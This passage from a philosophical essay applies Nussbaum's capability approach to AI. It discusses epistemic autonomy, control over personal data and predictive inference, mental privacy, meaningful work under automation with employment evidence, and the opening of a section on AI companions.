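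It is unclear what this right would guarantee. If it covers only private thought, superior machines could respect it while making every important decision themselves. If it also requires that human thinking have some effect on what happens, it becomes a right to take part in government, and Risse would have to explain why less capable judges should decide. Russell's and Dworkin's ideas may give a machine reason to admire human thought, but not necessarily to let humans make decisions. Risse describes his proposals as a manifesto that needs further work, and this proposal seems to need the most.

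A right also differs from a capability because it is a claim on somebody who has a duty to respect or fulfil it. People can have either without the other. A citizen may have a legal right to know who funds an AI adviser but be unable to find out because the answer is in a 90-page document. Another may have good independent sources but no right to them, because they come from a library that a local charity could close at any time. For Nussbaum, who treats the central capabilities as entitlements, Risse's rights would be ways of securing a capability, and a government would have to ask whether they made people better able to judge their sources.

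### A specification of two existing items

Forming and revising beliefs is something people do, so epistemic autonomy qualifies as a capability. Could someone lack it while being above all ten of Nussbaum's thresholds? A retired teacher could be healthy and educated, have good friends, and be free to speak and vote, yet get nearly all her information from one assistant whose provider secretly steers users toward its commercial and political partners. She might have no practical way to discover this.

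If the assistant steers the teacher's choice of pension, medical treatment or place to live, she cannot tell which of her reasons are sound, so she cannot reflect critically on the plan of her life and falls short in practical reason. If it misleads her only about matters that do not affect her plans, such as the causes of an old war, practical reason is less clearly involved. But Nussbaum's item on senses, imagination and thought covers reasoning about facts, and secret steering across every subject seems incompatible with the "truly human" reasoning that Nussbaum requires. So the teacher is not above all ten thresholds after all. Epistemic autonomy is a specification of both items, and placing it under practical reason alone would leave out the many beliefs that do not affect people's plans.

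The specification is still worth writing down, because the most obvious measures for these two items, schooling and freedom from censorship, would not help the teacher. Education alone does not seem sufficient in other cases either. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller with participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than with those who knew less (7.0 points). Most of what the teacher lacks is external. She needs a way to find out whose interests the assistant serves, and access to a source that does not share its errors.

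This suggests a threshold that a court or regulator could apply. For decisions with serious consequences, such as those about health, savings or voting, everyone should be able to find out who pays for the advice they get and what the adviser is trying to achieve. They should also be able to get an independent second opinion with enough time to use it. People who prefer to follow a religious leader or a trusted machine could accept this threshold, since it only requires that they can look elsewhere.

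Setting the threshold by what people end up believing would be a mistake. A government that measured autonomy by the accuracy of citizens' beliefs would have to decide which beliefs were accurate, including those about itself. It could also meet its target by installing a machine like the one in the village.

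## Control over personal data and over what is inferred from it

An AI adviser can tailor its arguments to a person only if it knows something about her. People also want a say over what others know about them for more ordinary reasons. Someone can lose a job because of a record of an illness, or a pension because a birth record is missing.

Leila, a hypothetical teacher, is being treated for depression. If she controls her data, she can *see* what her clinic, bank and phone company have on file about her. She can *correct* an entry that names the wrong drug, *withhold* her diagnosis from her headteacher and *move* her records to a new therapist. She can also choose when to *appear*, for example by letting the health ministry count her when it plans mental health services while staying hidden from advertisers.

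The EU's GDPR gives people legal rights to do much of this, but these rights alone do not give Leila the capability. She cannot correct a file she does not know exists, and a right to move her records is of little use if no other clinic's software can open them.

### Being counted and being left alone

Linnet Taylor, who studies data and law at Tilburg University, used the capability approach to build a theory of control over personal data and what is inferred from it. In *What is data justice?* (2017), she defines data justice as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" as a result of the digital data they produce.

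In an interview, *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), Taylor traces the idea to a tension between two fields. After mobile phones spread in poorer countries around 2005, development researchers hoped that phone data would reveal people whom governments had never counted, many of whom had no birth certificate, land title or bank account. Surveillance researchers warned that databases of poor people tend to be used to control them. Taylor accepts both points, and her theory has three pillars meant to address both.

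*Visibility* means people have some control over how they appear in data. They should be visible when this benefits them or is a reasonable part of living under a government, but not just because companies can profit from it. *Engagement with technology* means people can adopt a technology and share its benefits, or choose not to use it. Taylor thinks a school or a police force should not make anyone communicate through WhatsApp or Facebook, which would give their data to private companies. *Non-discrimination* means people can detect and stop bias in how systems treat them.

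Taylor illustrates the first two pillars with Aadhaar, India's national biometric database. Indians had to be enrolled in it to get welfare, and companies could then demand access to the same records. In 2018 India's Supreme Court struck down the rule that tied Aadhaar numbers to mobile phone accounts.

Taylor follows Sen in leaving the content of data justice to public reasoning, rather than proposing an eleventh item for Nussbaum's list. Her project begins by asking people in different regions what they need from data. Her pillars include things a person can do, such as appearing in data and staying out of a technology, but protection from biased treatment is largely a matter of fair procedure and of equal standing, which Nussbaum's list already covers under affiliation.

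In *Data justice and data solidarity*, Braun and Hummel (2022) support the theory but point out that people's claims to control can conflict. If enough patients withhold their records, researchers may miss a side effect that harms other patients. People also need to be counted in the data to get help, but this does not guarantee that they will get it. The data clearly showed that COVID-19 took a disproportionate toll on Black and Indigenous communities in North America, yet officials often distributed vaccines without regard to this.

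### How a system infers what nobody told it

Controlling one's records is not enough if a company can work out what they contain. Mühlhoff (2023), in *Predictive privacy*, explains how a platform can do this using information that other people disclose. Here is how it might classify Leila, with invented numbers:

1. A platform has 10 million users. Of these, 200,000 have stated in a survey or a support group whether they have had depression. Leila has not.
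2. Engineers match these statements with traces the platform collects from everybody, such as the hours when people are online and the pages they like. They may delete the names.
3. They train a model to find traces that go with depression. In the group as a whole, 10 per cent have had it. Among those who are often online at 3 a.m. and have begun to post less, the figure is 30 per cent.
4. They run the model on the other 9.8 million users. Leila's traces fit the pattern, so she gets a score of 0.3.
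5. A lender sets a cut-off at 0.25 and offers worse terms to everyone above it.

Nobody stole Leila's medical file, and she may have consented to everything the platform recorded about her. She let it log her activity to run the service, and the 200,000 agreed to share facts about themselves, but nobody agreed to let the platform expose Leila. She never gave the platform her diagnosis, so withholding it does not help. If half of the 200,000 refused to take part, the other 100,000 would probably be enough to train the model.

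She would also find it hard to correct her score. Of every 100 people who score 0.3, about 70 have not had depression, but the lender treats all 100 alike. If one of those 70 complains, the lender can reply that 30 per cent is the right figure for people like her. Mühlhoff calls the step from a statistic about a group to a bet on one person the *prediction gap*. He holds that a prediction made without someone's knowledge or against their will violates their privacy if it could lead to unequal treatment, whether or not it is accurate.

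Anonymising data protects against a different danger, that people will be identified from their records. In the late 1990s Massachusetts released hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependants, without names, addresses or social security numbers. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney still identified the governor's records by linking them to other data. Better anonymisation might have protected him, but it wouldn't help Leila, because the model works without the identities of the people in its training data. Mühlhoff complains that the GDPR leaves anonymised data, and the models companies derive from it, largely unregulated.

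The law sometimes protects inferred facts. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the name of an official's partner counts as sensitive data if it indirectly reveals the official's sexual orientation. But by this reasoning, if a system could infer sensitive facts from any data, all data would be sensitive and the category would no longer be useful.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, doubt that AI is so powerful. They examine a well-known study in which researchers claimed to find markers of depression in the colours of social media photographs. The researchers had paid online workers to fill in a depression questionnaire, divided them into "depressed" and "healthy" by their answers, and trained a model to tell the two groups' photographs apart. A clinician would use such a questionnaire only alongside interviews, a medical history and examinations. The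 model therefore learned to predict questionnaire answers rather than to diagnose an illness.

Errors can also accumulate when an inference has several steps. Another study used a phone's motion sensor to infer how people were walking, and then used their gait to infer their emotions. If each step were right 80 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only 64 per cent of the time.

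These are good reasons to distrust many published claims, but photograph colours are unusually weak evidence. Someone who describes her sleep, appetite and mood to a chatbot gives it much of the information the questionnaire collects. A bad model would also do harm, because a lender who believes the score will offer a healthy person with Leila's habits the same poor terms. People need some power over how institutions classify them, and the power to keep true facts secret is only part of that.

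### The setting the information came from

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* helps explain what is wrong with the lender's use of Leila's data. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. The theory describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it is shared. When Leila tells her therapist in confidence that she cannot sleep, the flow is appropriate. If the therapist tells the headteacher, the information and its subject stay the same, but the recipient and the terms change.

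On this view, making information public does not automatically permit every use of it. In *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data* (2019), researchers asked Facebook users whether health researchers could use particular items from their accounts. Participants refused permission for 41.2 per cent of the albums and notes that were already publicly visible. The figure may not hold for other people, since those who join a study about consent are a selected group, but people can clearly post something publicly and still object to a particular use of it.

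The theory has more trouble where a practice is too new to have norms, or where the norms are bad. Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026), in *CA-CI*, try to solve both problems by combining the theory with Nussbaum's list. They first add *purpose* to the description of a flow. Suppose a firm keeps records from its internal AI assistant for security, and later uses them to infer which employees are productive. The same firm holds the same records about the same people, so the change is easy to miss if the description leaves out purpose. They then require every flow to keep each person above the threshold for all ten capabilities, whatever the local norms are. A flow is permissible only if it fits its setting and meets this minimum.

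Evaluators judge how serious a harm is by asking which capabilities it reduces and whether it is likely to push anyone below a threshold. The table lists some of the harms they consider.

| Harm | Capabilities most affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| To reputation | Affiliation; control over one's environment | A "low-trust" label from one service affects hiring or credit elsewhere |
| Psychological | Emotions; practical reason; senses, imagination and thought | An AI companion makes its user dependent on it |
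| Economic | Control over one's environment | A seller sets prices using a customer's inferred weaknesses |
| To relationships | Affiliation; emotions; practical reason | Colleagues stop talking freely because their employer monitors them |
| To autonomy | Any of the ten, often practical reason | An advertiser exploits an inferred vulnerability to steer someone's choices |

In slides for a 2026 conference, Roemmich and colleagues apply the method to Foodinho, an Italian delivery company. A customer's rating of a delivery helps the company evaluate its service, but the rating's purpose changes when the company also uses it to rank riders and make decisions about their work. Foodinho had not properly told riders that the ranking existed or how it could affect them, and gave them too little chance to contest it. Roemmich and colleagues conclude that riders need meaningful disclosure in order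 to exercise practical reason, and a way to contest decisions in order to have control over their environment.

The method can catch harms that ordinary data security would not prevent. A firm could encrypt the ratings perfectly and still use them to push a rider out of work without explanation. But the method is better at identifying which capabilities a practice affects than at deciding whether anyone has fallen below a threshold. Roemmich and colleagues say that a harm to autonomy can affect any capability, so almost every use of data will raise some concern. They support the method with examples, but it is not yet known whether two evaluators would agree if they assessed the same system separately.

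### Search, the body and self-respect

In an earlier draft, Roemmich and colleagues list the lack of an explicit mention of privacy as a gap in the capability approach. They fill the gap with a second theory and leave Nussbaum's ten capabilities unchanged. But three of her phrases already come close to covering privacy.

Freedom from unwarranted search, which she places under control over one's environment, protects Leila if the police read her therapy notes without good reason. It fits the lender's score less well, because the platform did not open anything of hers. Bodily integrity protects workers whose employer forces them to wear heart monitors, if it includes authority over one's own body, as Roemmich and colleagues take it to. It does not obviously cover the pages Leila has liked. The social bases of self-respect, which belong to affiliation, come closest to covering the lender's score,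 because a lender who secretly charges people more for a suspected illness does not treat them as equals.

The harder case is an inference that nobody acts on. Suppose an engineer at the platform looks up Leila's score out of curiosity and never mentions it. She gets the same loan and keeps the same friends. Most people would still think he had wronged her, as an undetected voyeur wrongs the person he watches. *Predictive analytics and the GDPR* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) likewise argues that predicting personal information about people can itself invade their privacy.

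The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that people need to control what others know about them to have different kinds of relationships. Leila tells her sister things she does not tell her headteacher, which is part of what makes the two relationships different. If anyone could look up her mood, she would lose much of her ability to relate to people on different terms, which is part of living with and toward others. Affiliation can therefore cover even a mood score that no institution uses, although one curious engineer looking at the score would not put Leila below the threshold for affiliation.

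Control over personal data thus looks like a more specific form of several existing capabilities. There is a practical reason to give it its own statute or regulator, because an official responsible for only one of those capabilities would see only part of what people lose without that control. But Nussbaum has been wary of treating privacy as a single value, partly because men have used the privacy of the home to keep the law away from domestic violence.

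Inferences need an explicit mention because none of her phrases refers to them. One possible threshold is that whenever an employer, lender or public office uses an inference about someone's health, mood, beliefs or sexuality, that person can find out, challenge the inference and have the decision made without it.

### Mental privacy

People can usually keep some thoughts and moods private by not talking about them, but they cannot stop their brains from producing signals that a sensor may pick up. Engelmann and Nissenbaum mention virtual and augmented reality headsets that use bodily and neural data to infer stress and intentions.

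A haulage firm might make its lorry drivers wear a headset that sounds an alarm when they become drowsy. This may prevent fatal crashes, but the signals used to detect drowsiness could also show that a driver's attention wandered while his manager was speaking. Even if he remains free to speak, vote and worship, and the firm never punishes him for his thoughts, he may start trying to control them because he knows someone might be monitoring them.

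Mental privacy is the most plausible candidate for a new item in this area. Nussbaum's item on senses, imagination and thought protects free expression and religious exercise, but it doesn't mention keeping unexpressed thoughts private. Such thoughts hardly needed protection until recently, because nobody could measure them. Still, the capability seems to be the same as before, because the item is meant to protect free use of the mind, and people who have to police their own attention don't have that. Governments may now have to protect a privacy that people used to have without anyone's help.

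The danger is easy to exaggerate. Consumer headsets measure rough states such as drowsiness, not the content of thoughts. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reconstructed the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining, but they needed a large brain scanner and about 16 hours of recordings from each participant to train the decoder. Participants could defeat it by thinking about something else. By 2025 the group had cut the training to about an hour, so such practical obstacles may not last.

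In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-therapeutic use on children, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It does not bind governments, which have to pass their own laws to give it effect.

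Legislators also have to decide whether to protect only brain signals or also mental states inferred from other data. California added neural data to its list of sensitive information in 2024, but its definition leaves out anything inferred from non-neural information. Roemmich and colleagues see a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which bans most emotion recognition at work when it uses biometric data but may not cover it when it uses text. A rule about what employers may infer would protect a worker better than a rule about sensors, because it matters little to her whether her employer learned that she was depressed from a headset or from her emails. The driver's headset could sound its alarm without storing or sending any data.

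### Data about groups

Fernández Nuez (2025), in *Data and the sensorium, or what data can teach us about ourselves*, describes the capability approach as treating the individual as the main controller of her own well-being. Critics can object that individual control works poorly for data, because much of it concerns several people at once. *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent* (2020) argues that nobody in a social network controls the information about them, since others can infer it from their friends. An army could also use anonymous phone data to find refugees crossing a border without identifying any of them.

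The objection shows that individual consent is a poor tool, but individuals may still have a capability that needs protecting. Health also depends partly on other people's choices, since a child is more likely to catch measles if other families don't vaccinate. A government secures health for each person through measures that cover everyone, and it can do the same for control over data. Mühlhoff proposes letting affected groups exercise rights such as access and deletion together. This would also fit Risse's distinction between people known as individuals and people known as members of a group.

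Group control also has dangers, since a community's leaders might agree to share data that exposes women who have left their husbands. Under Nussbaum's theory, each member must be above the thresholds, so the group's consent is not enough to justify sharing the data.

Mühlhoff also agrees with theorists who hold that people should not be entirely free to decide what they disclose about themselves to data companies. Limiting this freedom is risky because, although a gay man who states his orientation on his profile may help a model classify others, stopping him would restrict his freedom of expression and affiliation. Regulating the people who build and use the model would be better.

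### The burden of control

Few people have the time or knowledge to manage their data. In 2008 the researchers Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year just to read the privacy policies of the websites she visited. If control means making every decision about one's data oneself, it may most benefit educated people with spare time, and companies can blame everyone else for clicking "agree".

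This objection is more serious for consent forms than for the capability, because people can have a real opportunity without controlling every part of it. Sen makes a similar point about epidemics. When a government eliminates malaria, people become free to live the healthy lives they would choose, even though they don't control the campaign. A ban on using inferred illness to set loan terms would likewise protect Leila without requiring her to adjust any settings.

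Braun and Hummel observe that someone refused a loan may see nothing wrong until she learns that others like her keep being refused too. A union or consumer group could collect such cases and challenge the lender on everyone's behalf, which is part of what Braun and Hummel mean by data solidarity.

People will still have some choices about sharing data, and designers can reduce the penalty for refusing. *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) considers systems in which sharing some data is optional. Suppose an insurer invites 100 drivers of the same age to share their driving records. Sixty accept, and their claims will average £400. The other 40 will average £700, so the insurer's model associates refusal with higher claims, and the insurer charges them £700 each. The paper proposes giving anyone who refuses the best estimate for all people with the same basic characteristics, including those who shared,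 which here would be £520.

The paper proves that such a model can predict at least as accurately as the best model that ignores the optional data. But the insurer can still lose money. If the 60 drivers who share pay £400 on average and the other 40 pay £520, the insurer collects £44,800 and pays out £52,000. To break even, it would have to charge every driver about £72 more, so those who share their data would pay part of the cost of letting the others refuse.

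## Meaningful work when machines can do the job

Unlike privacy, work already has its own clause on Nussbaum's list, which covers seeking employment on equal terms and, at work, using practical reason and being recognised by fellow workers. The clause does not guarantee that jobs will exist, which matters more if machines can do most of what employers now pay people to do.

### What Weidel would add

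In *Moving Towards a Capability for Meaningful Labor*, Weidel (2018) argues that Nussbaum's list needs a separate capability for meaningful labour. He points out that Nussbaum took her idea of a truly human life partly from the early Marx, but thinks she left out the most important part of Marx's view. For Marx, people become fully human by shaping the world and producing things that satisfy their needs. Weidel concludes that someone who has no productive outlet, or has one that doesn't let her use practical reason, is not living a fully human life.

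Meaningful labour, as he defines it, creates something instead of consuming it. The product may be a song, or relief for somebody who needs care. The person must also choose the labour freely and be able to develop through it. A woman who looks after her mother at home may be doing meaningful labour without a wage. He contrasts this with labour that people, given their own idea of a good life, would see reason to do only to obtain basic necessities, such as labelling boxes just to pay the rent.

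Unpaid care is the best reason to change Nussbaum's clause on work. A father who cares full-time for a disabled son is not seeking employment and has no fellow workers, so her wording barely applies to him. But she could fix this without adding an eleventh capability by rewording the clause to cover both paid and unpaid work.

Weidel's Marxian premise, that people become fully human by producing things, is harder to accept because Nussbaum's list is not meant to rest on any comprehensive doctrine, as *Labor Law and the Capabilities Approach* points out. A monk who lives on alms and spends his days in contemplation would reject the premise. He might still support an opportunity for others to do meaningful labour, but for a different reason.

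The definition is also so broad that few people lack the capability, since anyone with a kitchen and some free time can create something. AI does little to threaten creation in this sense, because people can still write songs even if a machine writes better ones. Any serious threat from AI must therefore be to something else that people get from work.

### Four things people get from a job

A translator who puts hospital leaflets into Somali earns an *income*. She uses *skill* to find phrases that patients will understand. She gets *recognition* when doctors treat her as a colleague whose judgement counts. And she makes a *contribution*, because patients who cannot read English need the leaflets.

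The psychologist Marie Jahoda made a similar division, calling income the manifest benefit of a job and listing five latent ones: time structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and shared purpose. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on these benefits. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain best predicted wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also helped predict it, but social contact and regular activity did not.

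Governments know how to replace an income, but paying people doesn't make anyone need their work. Suppose an AI system can translate medical leaflets better than a human translator, in seconds and for almost nothing, and the state pays the translator her old salary for life. She can still translate for pleasure, and her friends can still admire her skill, but no patient will be worse off if she stops. If the same happened to most occupations, millions of people could live comfortably and have nothing to do that anybody else needed.

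The translator's work saved someone else's time even though the hospital could have replaced her, because another translator would have had to leave other work undone. If a program that anyone can copy could do the job, her work may no longer save anyone's time, since using the program may not take it away from other work.

A person can be worse than a machine at every task and still be useful. Suppose a machine can translate 100 pages or check 50 invoices in an hour, while a person can translate one page or check two invoices. If machine time is limited, a person who checks two invoices frees 1/25 of a machine-hour, enough for the machine to translate four more pages. Economists call this comparative advantage. Machines therefore threaten people's ability to contribute only if machine time is so cheap and plentiful that nobody would value the saving.

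### A discarded report, a cellist and a nurse

An analyst earns a good salary for carefully writing a weekly report. Her manager thanks her every Friday and deletes it unread. She has an income, exercises her skill and receives what she takes to be recognition. Most people would feel cheated if they found out, which suggests that they value contribution separately from income, skill and recognition. Some of this distress would be about the deception, but even if the manager had told her from the start that nobody would read the reports, she might reasonably think she was wasting her working life. It is less clear that she would fall below a minimum of dignity, since her family and neighbours may still depend on her outside work.

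A skill can be worth having even when somebody or something else does the job better. An amateur cellist has always been able to listen to recordings by much better players, and this has never made her own playing pointless. Although strangers do not need her playing, the other three members of her quartet need a cellist, and they want to play with a friend, not a machine.

The third case is a nurse who works beside a machine that calculates doses more accurately and detects sooner when a patient is getting worse. Patients still prefer the nurse. If a frightened patient wants the attention of someone who knows what fear is like, the machine is better at only part of what the patient wants, and the nurse still contributes. Her job still isn't safe, because the hospital may decide it can no longer afford her, and patients may change their minds if the machine saves many more lives. But the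 hospital could also use the machine for monitoring and keep the nurse at the bedside.

The threat to contribution is greatest where people want only a result, such as a correct tax return, and much smaller where they want a particular person, or at least a human, to take part.

### Arguments for welcoming automation

John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes on the philosophy of technology, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they do not always appreciate, and that we should hasten the day when human workers are no longer useful. His reasons include income inequality and the working conditions of people who find work through online platforms.

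A worker who says she loves her job does not refute Danaher's case for abolishing jobs. Capability theorists can't easily insist otherwise, because they also distrust the contentment of people with few alternatives. But Danaher then needs evidence that she is mistaken. Unequal pay and bad conditions are also as much a reason to improve jobs as to abolish them.

He is much less cheerful about automation outside work. He warns that it can block human achievement, manipulate people and turn them into passive recipients of benefits, so he shares much of the worry about contribution. He considers one remedy, in which people merge with machines to remain useful. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects this partly because people would still have to spend their lives working. He prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which people pursue their projects in virtual worlds sustained by technology.

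If machines did all the necessary work and people played games instead, people could still develop many skills and be recognized for them. They could also make some contribution to others, as a goalkeeper does to a football team, but the team needs a goalkeeper only because people agreed to play football. Someone who wants to relieve hunger or illness can't satisfy that wish by playing a game. She would lose something, though she should welcome the loss if machines had already fed the hungry and cured the sick.

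Siapka (2026), in *AI as threat or friend to workers?*, applies the capability approach to AI and work. She thinks automation is desirable when it replaces harsh, dangerous or dehumanising work, but undesirable when employers use it to manage people in ways that make their work more gruelling, or only to get more output from each worker. She also stresses a capability for leisure, because people need time and mental space to take part in politics and community life. If AI makes a country richer, the country could pay for a four-day week, a universal basic income, or a participation income, which goes to people who do something socially useful. People could then refuse work that doesn't improve their capabilities.

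This gives policymakers a way to judge particular uses of AI. By this test, they could approve a warehouse robot that lifts heavy boxes but not a program that makes the remaining staff walk faster. Siapka says her agenda does not depend on the exact state of AI, but part of it seems to. Today, people who no longer have to do dangerous jobs may find better ones. If machines could do nearly everything, the state could still provide leisure, but opportunities for meaningful work would depend on whether anyone still wanted people to do it.

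A third view is that mastery or contribution is what matters, and that paid work is only one way to get them. The example of the cellist shows that someone can keep their mastery without a job. Contribution is close to Wolff and de-Shalit's category of doing good to others, and both can be treated as more specific forms of affiliation. On this view, carers and volunteers contribute just as employees do. The view seems right about what a job is for, but it understates how hard it currently is to lose one.

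### People who already live without paid work

Most people do not stop working as soon as they can afford to. In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues review, between 85 and 89 per cent of lottery winners kept working, although average prizes ranged from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million. Many Swedish winners used the money to take unpaid leave or work shorter hours. They seem to have wanted less work rather than none, which fits Siapka's proposals better than Danaher's.

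When people lose their jobs involuntarily, their life satisfaction and mental health often decline, even though their day-to-day mood may be about the same as that of people with jobs. After plant closures in Denmark, mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79 per cent higher in the first year and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Denmark has a strong welfare system, so lost income is unlikely to be the only cause.

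Most retirees do well. In one study that followed people into retirement, wellbeing changed little for about 70 per cent, dipped and then recovered for about 25 per cent, and improved for about 5 per cent. But the 20 to 30 per cent of workers who feel forced to retire fare much worse. Someone dismissed by an employer lacks the choice that a voluntary retiree has, and that Gandhi had when he fasted.

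Recognition explains another part of the difference. In a German study, unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement age, though their income and daily routine hardly changed and presumably nobody needed them more than before. They had simply moved from a group that others expect to work into one that others think has earned a rest. A British study found that unemployment does less harm to people whose partners, or many others of the same sex in their region, are also unemployed. If work became rare, people might stop looking down on those without it. That may take time, since 67 per cent of respondents in a recent American poll said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

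Retirees can also replace some of what they got from work by volunteering. Older people benefit from as little as one hour a week and gain little more beyond two hours. They benefit more when they feel appreciated. People may therefore need far less purposeful activity than a full-time job provides.

However, this evidence comes from a world in which charities need volunteers. If machines could run a food bank better without them, volunteers who knew they were getting in the way might benefit less. Studies of today's retirees cannot settle this, because no retiree has lived in such a world. Chan and colleagues warn that future societies may differ greatly from those in their review. They also excluded trials of universal basic income, so their conclusion that income alone would not be enough rests on indirect evidence.

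### Jobs for young workers

Employment statistics can show whether AI is already making it harder to get a job. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from ADP, an American payroll company, for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how exposed the tasks involved are to language models. They found no sign of widespread job losses up to June 2026.

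Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 10 per cent in the other three groups. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The decline came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to do tasks for them, and did not appear in the same way where they use it mainly as an aid.

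Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as description, not as proof that AI caused the decline. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The result also weakens when they control for the share of graduates in each occupation. In the comparison they use to check for earlier trends, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed group without this control, and 9 points with it. The smaller difference is only weakly significant. Something other than AI may have affected graduate jobs, or AI may be affecting those jobs in particular.

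Remote work is the main alternative to AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They point out that the jobs most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. When AI and remote work are considered separately, a large increase (two standard deviations) in exposure to either one predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. According to the University of Warwick's *remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring*, the decline is more closely linked to remote work.

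*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), published on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, argues that managers find it harder to train new staff at a distance, and estimates that remote work explains 64 per cent of the recent rise in unemployment among young American graduates. Junior hiring also began to decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that the effects of remote work and AI may be connected, because remote work broke junior jobs into routine tasks that machines could then take over.

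When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the difference falls only from 18 points to 15. One team measures the number of young people in work and the other measures the junior share of new hires, so both may be partly right. A 23-year-old who cannot get a first job has lost an opportunity either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is remote work, firms could bring new staff into the office and train them there.

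We cannot predict from these studies how many jobs would be left if machines could do almost everything. The main exposure ratings that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use come from GPT-4, a 2023 model much weaker than current ones. They also make no forecast, because the outcome depends on how the technology develops and how firms, workers and governments respond.

### Which tasks people keep

People who keep their jobs may still lose the parts they value most. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate tasks they knew well for qualities such as creativity, happiness and freedom. They used a language model to extend the ratings from these 171 tasks to 10,131, and a patent-based index to estimate which tasks AI could perform or greatly speed up.

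Tasks more exposed to AI tended to involve more creativity, happiness and freedom, while less exposed tasks tended to involve more personal contact and emotional awareness. For example, drafting an art director's first layouts is exposed, but counselling students is not. The differences may be small, since the researchers counted any difference of at least 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The result for creativity did not hold up when they used only the human ratings.

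*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful picture, apparently from the same group of workers. Workers rated how pointless each task felt and how much they wanted an AI to do it. When a task scored one standard deviation higher for pointlessness, their wish to hand it over was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording vital signs less so.

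These findings are compatible, because what AI can do differs from what workers want it to do. The nurse has more time to use her judgement if the hospital automates her record-keeping, but if it automates the diagnosis and leaves her the forms, she keeps her pay and title and has much less of what Nussbaum's clause describes. Neither study followed workers before and after their employers introduced AI, so they do not show which outcome is more common.

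Whether people keep meaningful work depends largely on who decides what to automate. In *Meaningful Labour, Employee Ownership, and Workplace Democracy*, McGranahan (2020) replies to Weidel that making work meaningful requires looking at how firms are owned and managed, and recommends employee-owned and democratic businesses. Nurses who ran their own clinic could keep doing the diagnostic work. But they would still have to compete with clinics that automated it, and they could not justify keeping it if patients got worse care as a result.

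### What a government could guarantee

The most ambitious guarantee would be a job for everyone who wants one. Some evidence suggests that public jobs can do people lasting good. In the 1930s the Civilian Conservation Corps employed young American men on environmental projects, and according to research that Chan and colleagues cite, taking part lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. Public-sector workers in Arab countries also report higher life satisfaction than private-sector workers, although in the Gulf states this may be partly because their jobs pay better and have lighter workloads.

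A guaranteed job secures an income and often some recognition, but it lets people contribute only if there is useful work left to do. If there isn't, the state would be paying people for useless work, such as writing reports that nobody reads, and they would probably realize it was useless.

Nussbaum's clause requires only a fair chance at a job. This protects people from discrimination, which matters a great deal when there are many jobs. But if a thousand people have an equal chance at one job, 999 won't get it, however fair the selection is. If jobs became that scarce, a right to seek one would do little to secure the capability to work.

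A government could instead guarantee people the time and means for other projects, through a basic income, training, and access to workshops or musical instruments. This would secure most of what Weidel describes as meaningful labour, as well as the cellist's mastery. It would also make people dependent on whoever pays them, which carries risks. Chan and colleagues compare this dependence to that of spouses who have given up paid work. When couples divorce after 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent.

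Governments can support places where people already need one another by funding choirs, sports clubs and conservation groups, paying people who care for relatives, or requiring hospitals to offer a human nurse. A possible threshold is that everyone should have enough time and money, and a place within reach, to regularly do something that other people want from them. A person with a job might meet the threshold at work, and someone who prefers solitude, such as a monk, could decline. Governments cannot order people to need one another, so how far they could secure this threshold when machines do most things better would depend on how much people still wanted from each other.

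## Human company when artificial company is available

Machines can compete with people as company as well as at work. An *AI companion* is a chatbot that maintains a personal relationship with its user as a friend, partner, relative or fictional character. CNA's *'Like my lover'* cites a 2025 study by Common Sense Media which found that nearly three in four American teenagers had used one. Nussbaum's item on affiliation includes showing concern for "other human beings", a phrase that needed no defence when only humans could hold a conversation.

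### Three ways to protect human contact

The simplest proposal is a capability to form relationships with other people. Affiliation already covers this, so the proposal adds only an explicit statement that relationships with chatbots do not count. That statement has to be argued for, but it can go under Affiliation rather than under a new eleventh heading.

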